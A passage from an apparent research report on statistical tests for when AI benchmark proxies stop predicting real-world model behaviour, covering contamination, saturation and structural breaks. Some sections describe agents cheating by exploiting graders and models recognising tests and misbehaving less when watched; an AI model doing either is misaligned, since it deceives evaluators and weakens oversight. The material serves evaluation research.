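The correction requires suitable practice data and permission to train the model, so an outside evaluator could not normally apply it to a competitor's unreleased chatbot. It also measures what a model can do after practice, which may differ from what users get. It would usually defeat the purpose of a safety test, because training every chatbot to give good answers to requests for help with fraud would remove the differences in behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.

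Developers can gain a lot by targeting particular benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing training text to suit a group of benchmarks improved performance as much as using 1.8 to 2.8 times the compute with existing selection methods. Choosing text to suit a single benchmark raised that benchmark's score most but often lowered scores on others. A proxy could therefore rise while its target fell, even if the two had always risen together before.

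### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a more direct version of the same problem, in which test material influences training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies agents that take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, describes three routes. Items from a common source can end up in both the training and test data. Near-copies of test items can get past a search for exact matches. Developers can also test repeatedly on the same questions and keep whatever scores best, so their choices pass information about the test to the model. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP against full validation sets while developing it.

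The effect of having test data in the training set varies. Radford and colleagues found a median overlap of 2.2% between CLIP's training images and 35 test sets. They could attribute a gain in overall accuracy of at most 0.6 points to this overlap, far too little to explain CLIP's departure from the line. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise doubt that memorised questions explain most of the advantage of newer language models. On the ARC Challenge and HellaSwag benchmarks, newer models had no significant advantage in the original format but a large one when the same questions were in MMLU's format. GPT-5.2's recall of details from SWE-bench Verified suggests that memorisation can matter much more on other tests.

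Evaluators often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cut-off. A drop suggests that the model had seen the older questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the result of this check depends heavily on how the questions are written. They tested eight models on 1,643 problems that a language model had written from mathematics and physics papers. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after the cut-off. When they instead made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of a similar set of mathematics papers, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cut-off for the three models they tested. In a smaller test on their own set of papers, it fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

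The models had probably seen many of the older papers in both cases, but this helped only when the questions repeated the original wording. A steady score across the cut-off therefore does not prove that the source material was absent from training. Contamination usually shifts new models to the right of an old fitted line. The shifts differ in size because each developer's data contain different parts of the test, so the points also scatter more widely.

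### A proxy that no longer separates models

As models improve, more of them get nearly everything right, and the remaining differences in their scores come increasingly from chance and faulty questions. If a test has n questions and a model's true score is p, the standard error of the logarithm of its odds of success is approximately

1 / √( n · p · (1 − p) )

On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of a model's score, measured in log-odds, is 0.10 for a model that scores 70% and 0.26 for one that scores 97%. The real differences between the best models may also have become smaller. If V is the variance of the real differences and E is the variance of the errors, a line fitted to the observed scores has only V/(V + E) of the true slope. If the older models scored around 70% and their real differences had a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope would be about 99% of the true one.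 If the new models score around 97% and their real differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be only about 57%, even though the underlying relation had not changed.

When models all get the maximum score on a test, there is no slope to estimate between their scores and their rates in real use. The GPT-5 models all have perfect scores on OpenAI's extremism test but different rates in real use, so a new model's perfect score could go with any of those rates.

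The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale when a test is too hard. All the Pythia models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so the test could not show that the larger ones were more capable. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice questions, differences between the older ones became visible. The compute needed to do better than guessing fell from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the R² between compute and accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

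Sometimes a relation has a flat stretch because of how the test was built. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level scores rose very quickly with model strength. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have predicted almost no improvement.

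### When the score changes its meaning

A given score on a test can come to represent something different even if the test's name and tasks stay the same. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

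In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. An agent can cheat by, for example, exploiting a weakness in the program that checks its work. The estimated horizon is lower if evaluators count such attempts as failures than if they count them as successes, and it usually falls in between if they leave them out.

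METR's highest time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times its lowest. Suppose an evaluator had fitted a line on logarithmic scales that uses agents' time horizons to predict how much work they complete for real customers. If the slope were 1, the highest and lowest forecasts for the model would differ by the same factor. If it were 0.5, they would differ by a factor of about 5 or more. The prediction interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the new model's proxy score.

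If the models in the calibration set rarely cheated, every rule for scoring cheating would have given them about the same horizon, so the old data can't show which rule to use for the new model. The right rule depends on what the horizon is meant to predict. A customer who needs working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities has reason to be more careful about doing so, because an agent that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, and scoring the attempt as a failure would then understate its ability.

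A change of this kind moves the new model's point sideways on a plot, and how far depends on how often the model cheated. Points for new models that cheat at different rates will scatter more widely around the old line under any scoring rule that doesn't match the target. Replacing an automatic grader or changing the definition of misbehaviour can have similar effects.

### Models that recognise tests

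Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change during training even if the test stays the same. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also reported causal evidence that it makes models less likely to act covertly against instructions. A model can therefore misbehave less in a test partly because it has become better at recognising the test.

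A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible error. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, a the share of test cases that it recognises, and k the fraction of its usual misbehaviour that remains in those cases. The measured rate is

x = r · [1 − a(1 − k)]

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test (k = 0), and the share of test cases it recognises (a) rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls from 0.98r to about 0.79r. This is a 19% improvement on the test with no change in real use. That fall is small compared with many of the forecast errors for the GPT-5 series. If the model recognised 95% of the cases, however, the measured rate would be a twentieth of r.

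The calculation assumes that the model recognises cases at random. If it mostly recognises the obvious traps, and those are also the cases in which it would otherwise misbehave, even 20.6% awareness could hide much more misbehaviour than the calculation suggests. Researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning will also miss any awareness it leaves out, which may have happened with GPT-5.2.

To measure how much awareness of being tested increases between released models, evaluators would have to give successive generations the same tests and detect awareness in the same way each time. A rise within one training run does not show this. If awareness did increase between generations, new models would fail the test less often without an equal improvement in real use, so they would fail in real use more often than the line fitted to earlier models predicts. If more capable models recognise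 tests more often, the slope will change too.

### Causes and their traces

Several causes can produce the same pattern in a plot, so a plot alone rarely shows why a relation broke. If new models fall below an upward-sloping line, for example, their developers may have aimed training at the proxy, or the models may have seen some of its questions. Giving every model extra practice, using new questions or changing the scoring rule can help to separate these explanations.

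| Cause | Example | Trace in a plot of target against proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers change their training methods or data | CLIP lost 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most older models lost about 12 | New models follow a different line, in this case above the old one |
| Safety training changes separately from capability | The correlation between capability and refusing to help with cyberattacks was −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models | The line shifts or its slope changes, sometimes from negative to positive |
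| Developers train towards the proxy | At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K | New models shift to the right and lie below an upward-sloping line |
| Test material gets into the training data | Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cut-off | New models shift to the right by different amounts, so the scatter widens |
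| The proxy saturates | GPT-5 models all had perfect scores on extremism but different rates in real use | Points pile up at one end of the proxy's scale |
| The score changes its meaning | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | Points move sideways depending on the scoring rule, and the scatter may widen |
| Models recognise tests more often | Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run | Measured misbehaviour falls more than real misbehaviour, so new models lie above the old line |

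## How to test whether a relation has broken

New models never fall exactly on a line fitted to old ones, so an evaluator who sees a gap has to decide whether ordinary scatter could have produced it. Statisticians and economists have standard tests for this, which work well with dozens of unrelated models on each side of a suspected break. AI evaluators often have only a few new models, several from the same developer, and in that case the tests can detect only a large break.

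### One new model

In an invented example, twelve old models have taken both a quick test (x) and a slow, expensive one (y), each scored from 0 to 100. Their quick scores average 50, and the squared distances from that average add up to 2,400. The fitted line is y = 5 + 0.8x, with a residual standard deviation of 4 points.

A new model scores 85 on the quick test, so the line predicts 73 on the slow one. By the usual formula for a prediction interval, the standard error of this forecast is

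4 · √(1 + 1/12 + 35²/2,400) ≈ 5.05

With 10 degrees of freedom (twelve models minus the line's two constants), the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.23, and the interval runs from about 62 to 84. A score of 60 on the slow test would be evidence of a break, but a score of 64, which is 9 points below the prediction, could be ordinary scatter. Even if nothing has changed, one new model in twenty will fall outside its interval by chance.

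This calculation treats the twelve old models as independent. If they come from a few families whose members tend to fall on the same side of the line, they may provide only as much information as four independent models with the same spread of scores. The multiplier then rises to 4.30 and the standard error to 6.67, so the interval runs from about 44 to 102. No model can score above 100, so the evaluator could detect a break only if the new model scored below 44, which is 29 points lower than predicted.

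With three models, the multiplier is 12.7. Three points minus two constants leave one degree of freedom, so the evaluator is in effect estimating the scatter from a single number. If the three models happen to lie close to a line, that estimate will be far too small. About 8% of the time, it will be less than a tenth of the true value. The new model's miss divided by its estimated standard error then behaves like one random draw from a bell curve divided by another, and the chance that this ratio lies between −T and T is

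(2/π) · arctan(T)

Setting this to 0.95 gives T = tan(85.5°), or about 12.7. OpenAI's researchers fitted each of their Challenging Prompts lines to only three models, so even a forecast 16 times too low would be weak evidence that the relation had changed.

### Several new models

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published two tests of whether old and new data follow the same line. His predictive test is for cases with few new data points:

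1. Fit a line to the old models alone and add up the squared residuals. Call the sum SSR_old.
2. Fit a line to the old and new models together and add up the squared residuals again. Call this sum SSR_all.
3. Calculate F = [(SSR_all − SSR_old)/n_new] / [SSR_old/(n_old − 2)].

If the relation has not changed, each new model should add about as much squared error as the old models' residual variance, and F should be near 1. In the example, SSR_old is 160. Suppose that adding three new models raises the total to 400. Then F = (240/3)/(160/10) = 5.0. This exceeds 3.71, the critical value for a 5% test, so it is evidence of a break. The total would rise this much if, for example, models with quick scores of 75, 80 and 85 each scored about 14 points below the old line. With only one new model, the test is equivalent to checking whether its score falls outside the prediction interval.

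Chow's other test is for cases with enough new models to fit a separate line to them:

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_old − SSR_new)/2] / [(SSR_old + SSR_new)/(n_old + n_new − 4)]

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare language models with people. One group of people rated how ethical 30 actions were, and another group rated slightly reworded versions with quite different meanings. For example, a man cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became a man cutting it off "to shave him". The language models rated both versions. The researchers then fitted lines predicting the ratings of the reworded actions from the ratings of the originals. Separate lines for people and for Llama 3.1 70B fitted significantly better than one common line (F = 5.47, p = 0.007), because the model's ratings changed less when the meaning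 changed. The result was similar for CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained to imitate people in psychology experiments (F = 6.36, p = 0.003).

An evaluator can compare two generations of models in the same way. But the test assumes that both groups scatter equally around their lines, and new models can scatter more widely even when their line has not moved. The test also assumes that the residuals are independent. In the comparison of people and models, both groups rated the same 30 actions, so an action that was unusual for one group may also have been unusual for the other.

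### A shifted line or a different slope

Chow's tests can show that new models depart from the old line, but not how. To find out, the evaluator can fit a single equation to all the models, with a variable D that is 0 for old models and 1 for new ones:

y = a + bx + cD + d(D·x)

The regression y = a + bx + cD + dDx covers both groups of models, where x is the proxy score, y is the behaviour it is meant to predict, and D is a dummy variable equal to 0 for old models and 1 for new ones. The old models' line is therefore a + bx, and the new models' line is (a + c) + (b + d)x. If only c differs from zero, the line has shifted up or down without changing its slope. If d differs from zero, the slope has changed. Testing whether c and d are both zero is the same as Chow's test for two groups.

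When the equation includes d, c measures the gap between the lines at x = 0, where there may be no models. Subtracting 80 from every quick score before fitting makes c the gap at a quick score of 80, which is more useful for judging new models that score around 80.

Suppose that three new models score 75, 80 and 85 on the quick test and 55, 61 and 64 on the slow one. The old line predicts 65, 69 and 73. Each model is inside its own prediction interval, but all three are well below the line. Three tests of the same data give different answers:

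| Test | Change it can detect | F | F needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's predictive test | Any departure by the three new models | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Chow's test for two groups | A shift, a change of slope or both | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Shift term alone (d fixed at 0) | A shift with no change of slope | 7.8 | 4.7 |

The shift test detects the change because it estimates only a common gap, and the three new models all miss by about the same amount. The estimated shift is −9 points, with a 95% interval from about −16 to −2. The three models provide almost no information about the slope because their quick scores are so close together. The estimated slope is 0.9 for the new models and 0.8 for the old ones, but that difference is uncertain by about 1.2 either way.

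An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results. Anyone who runs all three and reports the one that most strongly suggests a break will find breaks more than 5% of the time when there are none. The expected cause of a break can guide the choice. For example, if developers have trained towards the proxy, a shift is likely, so the shift test is a sensible choice.

### Whether AIME scores had shifted

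Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the best attainable score for each level of compute, also used a shift term to look for contamination. The target was accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, and the proxy was accuracy on MATH-500. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have seen its problems in training. Only those released after 6 February 2025 could have seen the AIME problems. If many had, the later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The equation was

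logit(AIME) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γD

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and D is 1 for models released after 6 February.

The estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models). Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was no clear sign of contamination but that they could not rule out a modest amount. That is a fair reading because, if the test was two-sided, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimated shift. The true shift could therefore be zero or more than twice the estimate.

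A significant shift would not have proved contamination either, because later models may have had more training in long mathematical reasoning, which could help more on competition problems than on MATH-500. The test also left out models whose MATH-500 scores were outside the range the two groups shared. This avoids extrapolation, but it excludes any later model that scored higher on MATH-500 than every earlier one, and those are the models a developer with a new flagship model would most want to know about.

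### When the date of the break is unknown

For the tests so far, the evaluator must choose the dividing date in advance. If the evaluator picks the date where the lines on a plot seem to separate most, the ordinary critical value is too low. The Quandt–Andrews test accounts for this search. The evaluator orders the models by release date, runs Chow's test for two groups at every possible date except those near the ends, and keeps the largest F.

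The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F across possible break dates in 1960, and Donald Andrews worked out critical values for it in 1993. For a line with an intercept and a slope, when the search skips the first and last 15% of the data, F must exceed about 5.9 in a large sample, compared with 3.0 for a date fixed in advance. These figures are only approximate for a few dozen models, so it is safer to simulate thousands of data sets from a single unbroken line and count how often the largest F is at least as high as the one from the real data.

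An evaluator can also check the relation each time a new model comes out. In the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, the evaluator predicts each model's result from a line fitted to all earlier models, divides the prediction error by its standard error and adds the result to a running total. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel while the relation holds, but accumulate after it shifts. If nine models in a row each score one standard error below the forecast, the total is −9, which is three times its standard deviation, even though no single error is unusual.

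Checking after every model creates many chances for a false alarm, so the limits must be wide. For m forecasts, the usual 5% limits start at about 0.95√m and widen to three times that. The example has fifteen models but only 13 forecasts, because fitting the first line takes two models, so the limit rises from about 3.4 to 10.3. The three new models that scored 55, 61 and 64 would lower the total by only about 4, so CUSUM would probably miss the shift found with the dummy term. CUSUM is better suited to a long series than to the first few models of a new generation.

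### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

A search for an unknown date lies behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability score that grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the analysis used the 17 that set a new record, and fitted

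score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is the release date. The score rises by b points a year until date τ, and by b + c points a year afterwards. The researchers tried 5,000 values of τ and chose the one that left the smallest squared error. It was 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The evidence that growth accelerated is fairly good. The researchers compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra constants. The bent line was better on both, and the published AIC values imply that the straight line had about 72% more squared error. The bent line also did better on AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled data sets, and on BIC in about 80%.

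The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval ends just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but this does not rule them out as the cause of the acceleration, because the equation does not allow scores to jump. If scores jumped in September and then grew faster, the two segments would have to meet at an earlier date. With the fitted growth rates, a jump of about 3 points would move the meeting point back to April.

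Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, much like the equation with dummy terms. It fitted this and seven other curves to early data, then compared how well each predicted later results. Separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures of capability. They showed a jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. On the index, Epoch AI later put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Several smooth curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data do not show how abrupt the change was. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

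This is a break in a trend over time, not in a relation between a proxy and a target. Predicting a capability score from a release date now requires a new trend line. But if the score is measured and used to predict performance on a harder task, the method may not need to change, because the relation between the two can hold even when scores rise faster. Faster progress does mean that new models sooner fall outside the range of the calibration set, where predictions are less certain.

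### Related models

Nearly all of these tests assume independent residuals, which is rarely true of AI models. Among 1,346 models that Zhang and colleagues list by base model, 1,222 are variants of just 17 base models. For families of equal size, a common approximation to the effective number of independent models is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between the residuals of two models in the same family. Twelve models in three families of four are worth only four independent models if ρ is 0.67, as in the second version of the worked example. If ρ were 0.5 and the families were of equal size, the 1,222 variants would be worth about 34.

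The formula is most accurate when all models in a family have the same proxy value, as when the proxy is the base model's training compute. When the proxy varies within families, the evaluator can estimate the slope by comparing models within the same family, because their shared error cancels. This does not help predict a new family's level, because nobody yet knows that family's shared error.

With at least a few dozen families, the evaluator can use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within each family, or resample whole families instead of single models. With only three families, both methods can be badly misleading, and it is more honest to average each family into one point and accept the wide interval.

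Family labels are also crude, because developers sometimes train models on the output of other companies' models. PhyloLM estimates family trees of language models by comparing how the models continue the same passages of text. An evaluator could assume that the correlation between two models' residuals falls with their distance on such a tree, as biologists do when they compare related species. The evaluator would still need to check that models with similar output also deviate from the fitted line in similar ways.

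New models can be related too. If the three that scored 55, 61 and 64 are versions of one base model, the shift of −9 points may be specific to that base model and not shared by the whole generation. This may not matter to a developer that only wants to predict its own next version, but an outside evaluator who wants to adjust the line for every developer needs to know which is the case.

### Many tests at once

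An evaluator who monitors many behaviours will find some apparent breaks by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In their study of reworded actions, Schröder and colleagues also found that the original and new ratings correlated at 0.54 for people and 0.83 for CENTAUR, a difference with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for eight comparisons raised the p-value to 0.119, so the difference was no longer significant.

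In the worked example, the F of 5.0 has a p-value of about 0.02. If this were one of nine tests, one for each category of misbehaviour, the corrected p-value would be about 0.2. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real breaks harder to detect. Missing a real break may be worse for a safety team than investigating a false one, so the team could reasonably use uncorrected results to decide what to investigate and corrected results to decide what to announce.

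Some relations fail a test for a break because they were chance correlations from the start, as several of the climate constraints may have been. To distinguish this from a real break, the evaluator needs to test the relation on old models that were not used to choose the proxy. If it fails on those too, it was probably a chance correlation.

### When a test finds no break

Failing to find a break does not show that a relation is stable, because the test may have had little chance of detecting a real change (low power). In the worked example with one new model and twelve independent old ones, the test would miss a real shift of 10 points more than half the time. The shift would have to be about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the twelve old models were equivalent to only four independent ones, the shift would have to be about 38 points for the same chance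 of detection.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which it acknowledges limited its power to detect a break.

An evaluator who wants to show that a relation is stable should use an equivalence test. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest shift that would not matter. One test then has to rule out an upward shift larger than the margin, and another has to rule out a downward one. If each is a 5% test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin.

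Suppose a shift of up to 5 points would not affect any decision. Even if the new model scored exactly 73, as predicted, the 90% interval for the shift would run from −9.2 to 9.2, so the evaluator could not claim that the relation was stable. If three new models with quick scores of 75, 80 and 85 all fell exactly on the old line, the interval would still run from about −5.8 to 5.8. When the single new model scores 64, the interval runs from about −18 to 0, so the evaluator cannot conclude either that the relation has broken or that it is stable.

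The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the data, based on the decision the forecast will inform. Otherwise they could choose a margin wide enough to declare almost any relation stable. When only errors in one direction are dangerous, such as more deception than predicted, a single test in that direction is enough. In the AIME study, an interval for γ and a margin set in advance would have shown how much contamination the data could rule out.

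A further option is to assume that the relation will change somewhat and widen the forecast accordingly. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, argue that scientists should expect a different slope, intercept and scatter in the next generation of climate models, because modellers will have improved the physics. They let the new slope vary randomly around the old one:

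β_new ~ N(β̂, σ̂² + σ_c²)

Here β̂ is the slope fitted to the old models, σ̂ is its standard error and σ_c is the extra uncertainty due to change between generations. The researcher sets σ_c according to how confident they are that the relation will hold. With 99% confidence and a positive slope, they choose σ_c so that the new slope has a 0.5% chance of being negative. The same confidence level determines how much extra uncertainty to allow in the intercept and the scatter.

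With 99% confidence in Cox's constraint on climate sensitivity, the 66% interval barely changes, from 2.20–3.38°C to 2.19–3.43°C. With 66% confidence, it widens to 1.81–3.79°C. In CMIP6, models whose temperature variability matched the Earth's had a typical sensitivity of 3.7°C, which is only inside the widest interval. This is only weak evidence for the lower confidence, because a 66% interval should miss a third of the time.

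The extra uncertainty matters more for a new AI model that scores far above the old ones. The Earth's temperature variability is near the middle of the climate models' range, where a change of slope makes little difference. In the worked example, the new model's quick score is 35 points above the old average. If the line can pivot around that average, the 95% interval roughly doubles, from 11 points either way to more than 20, even with 99% confidence in the relation.

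## What carries over to other developers' models

A regulator or customer sometimes has to judge a model from a developer that has released no earlier models or keeps their results private. The proxy then has to be calibrated entirely on other developers' models. It may not work for this developer's model even if it has stayed reliable over time for the others. For example, a proxy could work for years on OpenAI's models without ever working on Google's. It could also work for every developer this year and stop working next year. Relations between capability scores have mostly carried over to other developers, though often with large errors. The efficiency with which developers turn computing power into capability has not carried over. The main comparison of misbehaviour across developers covers only how their models rank.

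### Leaving out one developer

The usual test removes all of one developer's models, fits the relation on everyone else's, predicts the removed models, and repeats this for each developer. To see what it measures, write a model's result as

y = a + bx + u + e

where u is a shift shared by all of one developer's models and e is the scatter of the individual model. Let their standard deviations be τ and s. If the calibration set contains other models from the same developer, the evaluator can estimate u from how far those models fall from the line. For a new developer u is unknown, and the typical error is √(τ² + s²). Suppose that τ and s are both 5.8 points and that the line itself is known exactly. The typical error is then 8.2 points before the evaluator has seen any of the developer's models, 7.1 after one and close to 5.8 after many. Each developer supplies only one value of u, however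 many models it has released.

The fit in this test includes other companies' models from the same period as the tested ones, and even later models. As in a random test, it therefore already reflects any industry-wide change in training, which makes prediction easier than in a split by date. But a split by date usually leaves the developer's own earlier models in the fit, and this test removes them, which makes prediction harder. Someone forecasting a new company's first model can fit only on other developers' earlier releases, and none of the studies below tested that case.

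### Turning compute into capability

The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues make from capability scores assume one curve from capability to task performance for all model families. Families differ only in efficiency. For a model trained with compute C, capability is

S = ν + θ · log C

where ν and θ differ from family to family.

They express efficiency as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. For example, suppose Llama 2's capability rises by 1 point with each tenfold increase in compute, and another family's model is 0.3 points better than a Llama 2 model trained with the same compute. Llama 2 would then need about twice as much compute (10^0.3 times) to match it.

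Within each family, the main capability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the lines differed between families. Many families contain only three to five models, so a high R² is fairly easy to get, but the same pattern was repeated across families.

The evidence for a shared curve from capability to task performance is less direct. Ruan and colleagues held out the strongest models rather than whole families, so their forecast for the largest Llama 2 model could draw on the smallest. But their reduced calibration set is somewhat reassuring. Its 12 models did nearly as well as all 47, and because they chose it by including or excluding whole families, it left out at least nine of the 21. Some of the stronger models it predicted probably came from those missing families.

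Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built family differences into a forecast for models that nobody has trained yet. They assume that a few underlying skills determine a model's scores on all benchmarks. For a model from family i with s parameters, trained on t tokens, skill k is

θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ · ln s + βₖ₂ · ln t + βₖ₃ · (ln s)(ln t)

Only the α terms are specific to each model family. They account for whatever makes one family more or less efficient than another, such as the quality of its training data. All families share the β terms and the curves that convert skills to benchmark scores.

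With 12 benchmarks and three skills, this structure requires fitting three constants for each new model family. A simpler method that gives each family its own shift on every benchmark requires 12, and if only one of the family's models is available, each shift is estimated from a single noisy score.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on data from 30 model families. They left out all but the smallest model of one family, then predicted how the larger ones would perform. Sloth was often more accurate than the alternatives, including a formula based on compute with no family terms. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with the same efficiency term (α) for every family did about as well, so differences in efficiency between families matter more on some benchmarks than on others. Knowledge seemed to depend heavily on model size and training data, and less on the family. Instruction following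 depended more on further training of the base model than on size and data.

This test is easier than predicting an unfamiliar developer's models, because the fit always includes one model from the family being tested. It can also include the developer's previous family, such as Llama 2 when the test is on Llama 3. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it needs at least one model from the family.

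### Predicting science scores from coding scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, left out whole developers. Amin, of the company ZEHEN Labs, collected scores for 34 leading models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Most of the scores are the developers' own. The proxy was SWE-bench Verified, and the target was the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The line fitted to all 34 models was

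GPQA = 46.4 + 0.513 · SWE-bench

with a correlation of 0.72 and a 95% prediction interval of about 16 points either way.

The table gives the average error for each of the four developers Amin left out, the only ones with at least three models. The last two columns come from refitting the line to Amin's published scores. One shows the error of a forecast that ignores coding scores and gives each of the developer's models the average GPQA score of the other developers' models. The other shows how far the developer's models were above (+) or below (−) the line on average.

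| Developer left out | Models | Error from coding scores (points) | Error ignoring coding scores (points) | Average distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 6.5 | 9.0 | +4.8 |
| Google | 5 | 7.3 | 11.8 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 10.6 | 7.2 | +8.0 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 12.4 | 14.1 | −12.0 |

The average forecast error across the four developers was 9.2 points with the coding scores and 10.5 without them. The proxy therefore helped only a little overall, and it made the forecasts for DeepSeek worse.

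Anthropic's error is the largest because seven of its eight models scored lower on GPQA than would be expected from other developers' models with the same coding scores. Amin describes Anthropic's models as leaning towards coding. DeepSeek's GPQA scores rose by only 0.23 points for each extra point on SWE-bench, so its early models were far above the line and V3.2 was below it. Google's rose by 1.15 points, but this falls to 0.57 without Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a single model can change this slope a lot.

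Amin attributes these patterns to how each developer trains its models. On this view, a shift caused by a new base model is permanent, while one caused by later training soon reverses. The evidence for this is thin. Amin's main example of a permanent shift is DeepSeek's move below the line, but the next DeepSeek model in the table, V4 Pro, is above it again.

Some outliers may reflect differences in test settings. GPT-5.4 appears twice in the table with the same coding score, but its GPQA score is 84.2 at the standard setting and 92.0 with more computing power. That difference is larger than the average error for OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost equal at coding but 17 points apart on GPQA. A shift common to all Anthropic models cannot explain that gap, and the table does not show whether both models had the same chance to reason before answering.

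Correcting for a developer's usual shift, as Sloth does for a model family, would have made the forecasts for Anthropic's later models less accurate. Anthropic's three oldest models in the table were on average 20 points below the other developers' line. Lowering the forecasts for its five later models by 20 points would have raised their average error from 7.8 to 12.8 points, because those models were closer to the line. A shift estimated from one generation may therefore not suit the next, even at the same company.

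The line predicted new models from familiar developers much better. Amin lists five that came out within weeks of the end of data collection in March 2026, all from developers already in the fit. The average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.3 for a forecast that each would match its predecessor in the table. Most of the five had coding scores in a range where the line already had many models, and one, GLM-5.1, has exactly the same two scores as its predecessor. Because the models were also released so soon after the cut-off, this result isn't enough to conclude that an unfamiliar developer is a bigger obstacle than time.

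### Predicting many benchmarks for an unfamiliar family

Smola predicted models' scores on many benchmarks from their scores on five, leaving out one model family at a time. On language-model leaderboards, a family usually meant models built on the same base architecture. For MTEB it meant models published by the same organisation, and for HELM and Epoch AI it meant models from the same developer. The table compares R² for the held-out families with R² for models held out at random.

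| Source of scores | Families left out | R², random models | R², left-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 8 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 9 | 0.736 | 0.726 |
| Epoch AI | 11 | 0.475 | 0.369 |
| MTEB, 2026 version | 15 | 0.764 | 0.602 |
| HELM Lite | 6 | 0.719 | 0.382 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 9 | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| HELM Classic | 4 | 0.541 | 0.683 |

Predictions were worse for left-out model families in eight of the 11 collections of scores that Smola tested. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 0.34, with the largest on HELM Lite, where later models had also been harder to predict. Smola reports no confidence intervals, and the two columns average the models differently, so the small differences mean little.

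The MMLU figures probably understate the loss, because Smola identified families by name. A Llama variant with an uninformative name would have stayed in the data used for the fit while he tested the Llama family.

On MTEB, the method chose almost the same five benchmarks whether or not a family was in the fit, so a worse choice of benchmarks can't explain much of the loss. The relations between benchmarks must have been different in the new family, and they differed far more in some families than in others. In the original MTEB data, R² was 0.868 for models from the developer Minish Lab but only 0.318 for those from Jina AI, so an evaluator who knew only the average could not have predicted how well the method would work for either family.

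### Misbehaviour at four developers

Rates of misbehaviour are harder to compare across companies than benchmark scores, because developers keep their users' conversations private and disagree about what a model should refuse to do. So Sheahan and Carroll did not use OpenAI's own categories of misbehaviour when they extended their WildChat test to other companies' models. They collected replies from 15 models, built by four developers, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag each reply that contained anything it classified as misaligned.

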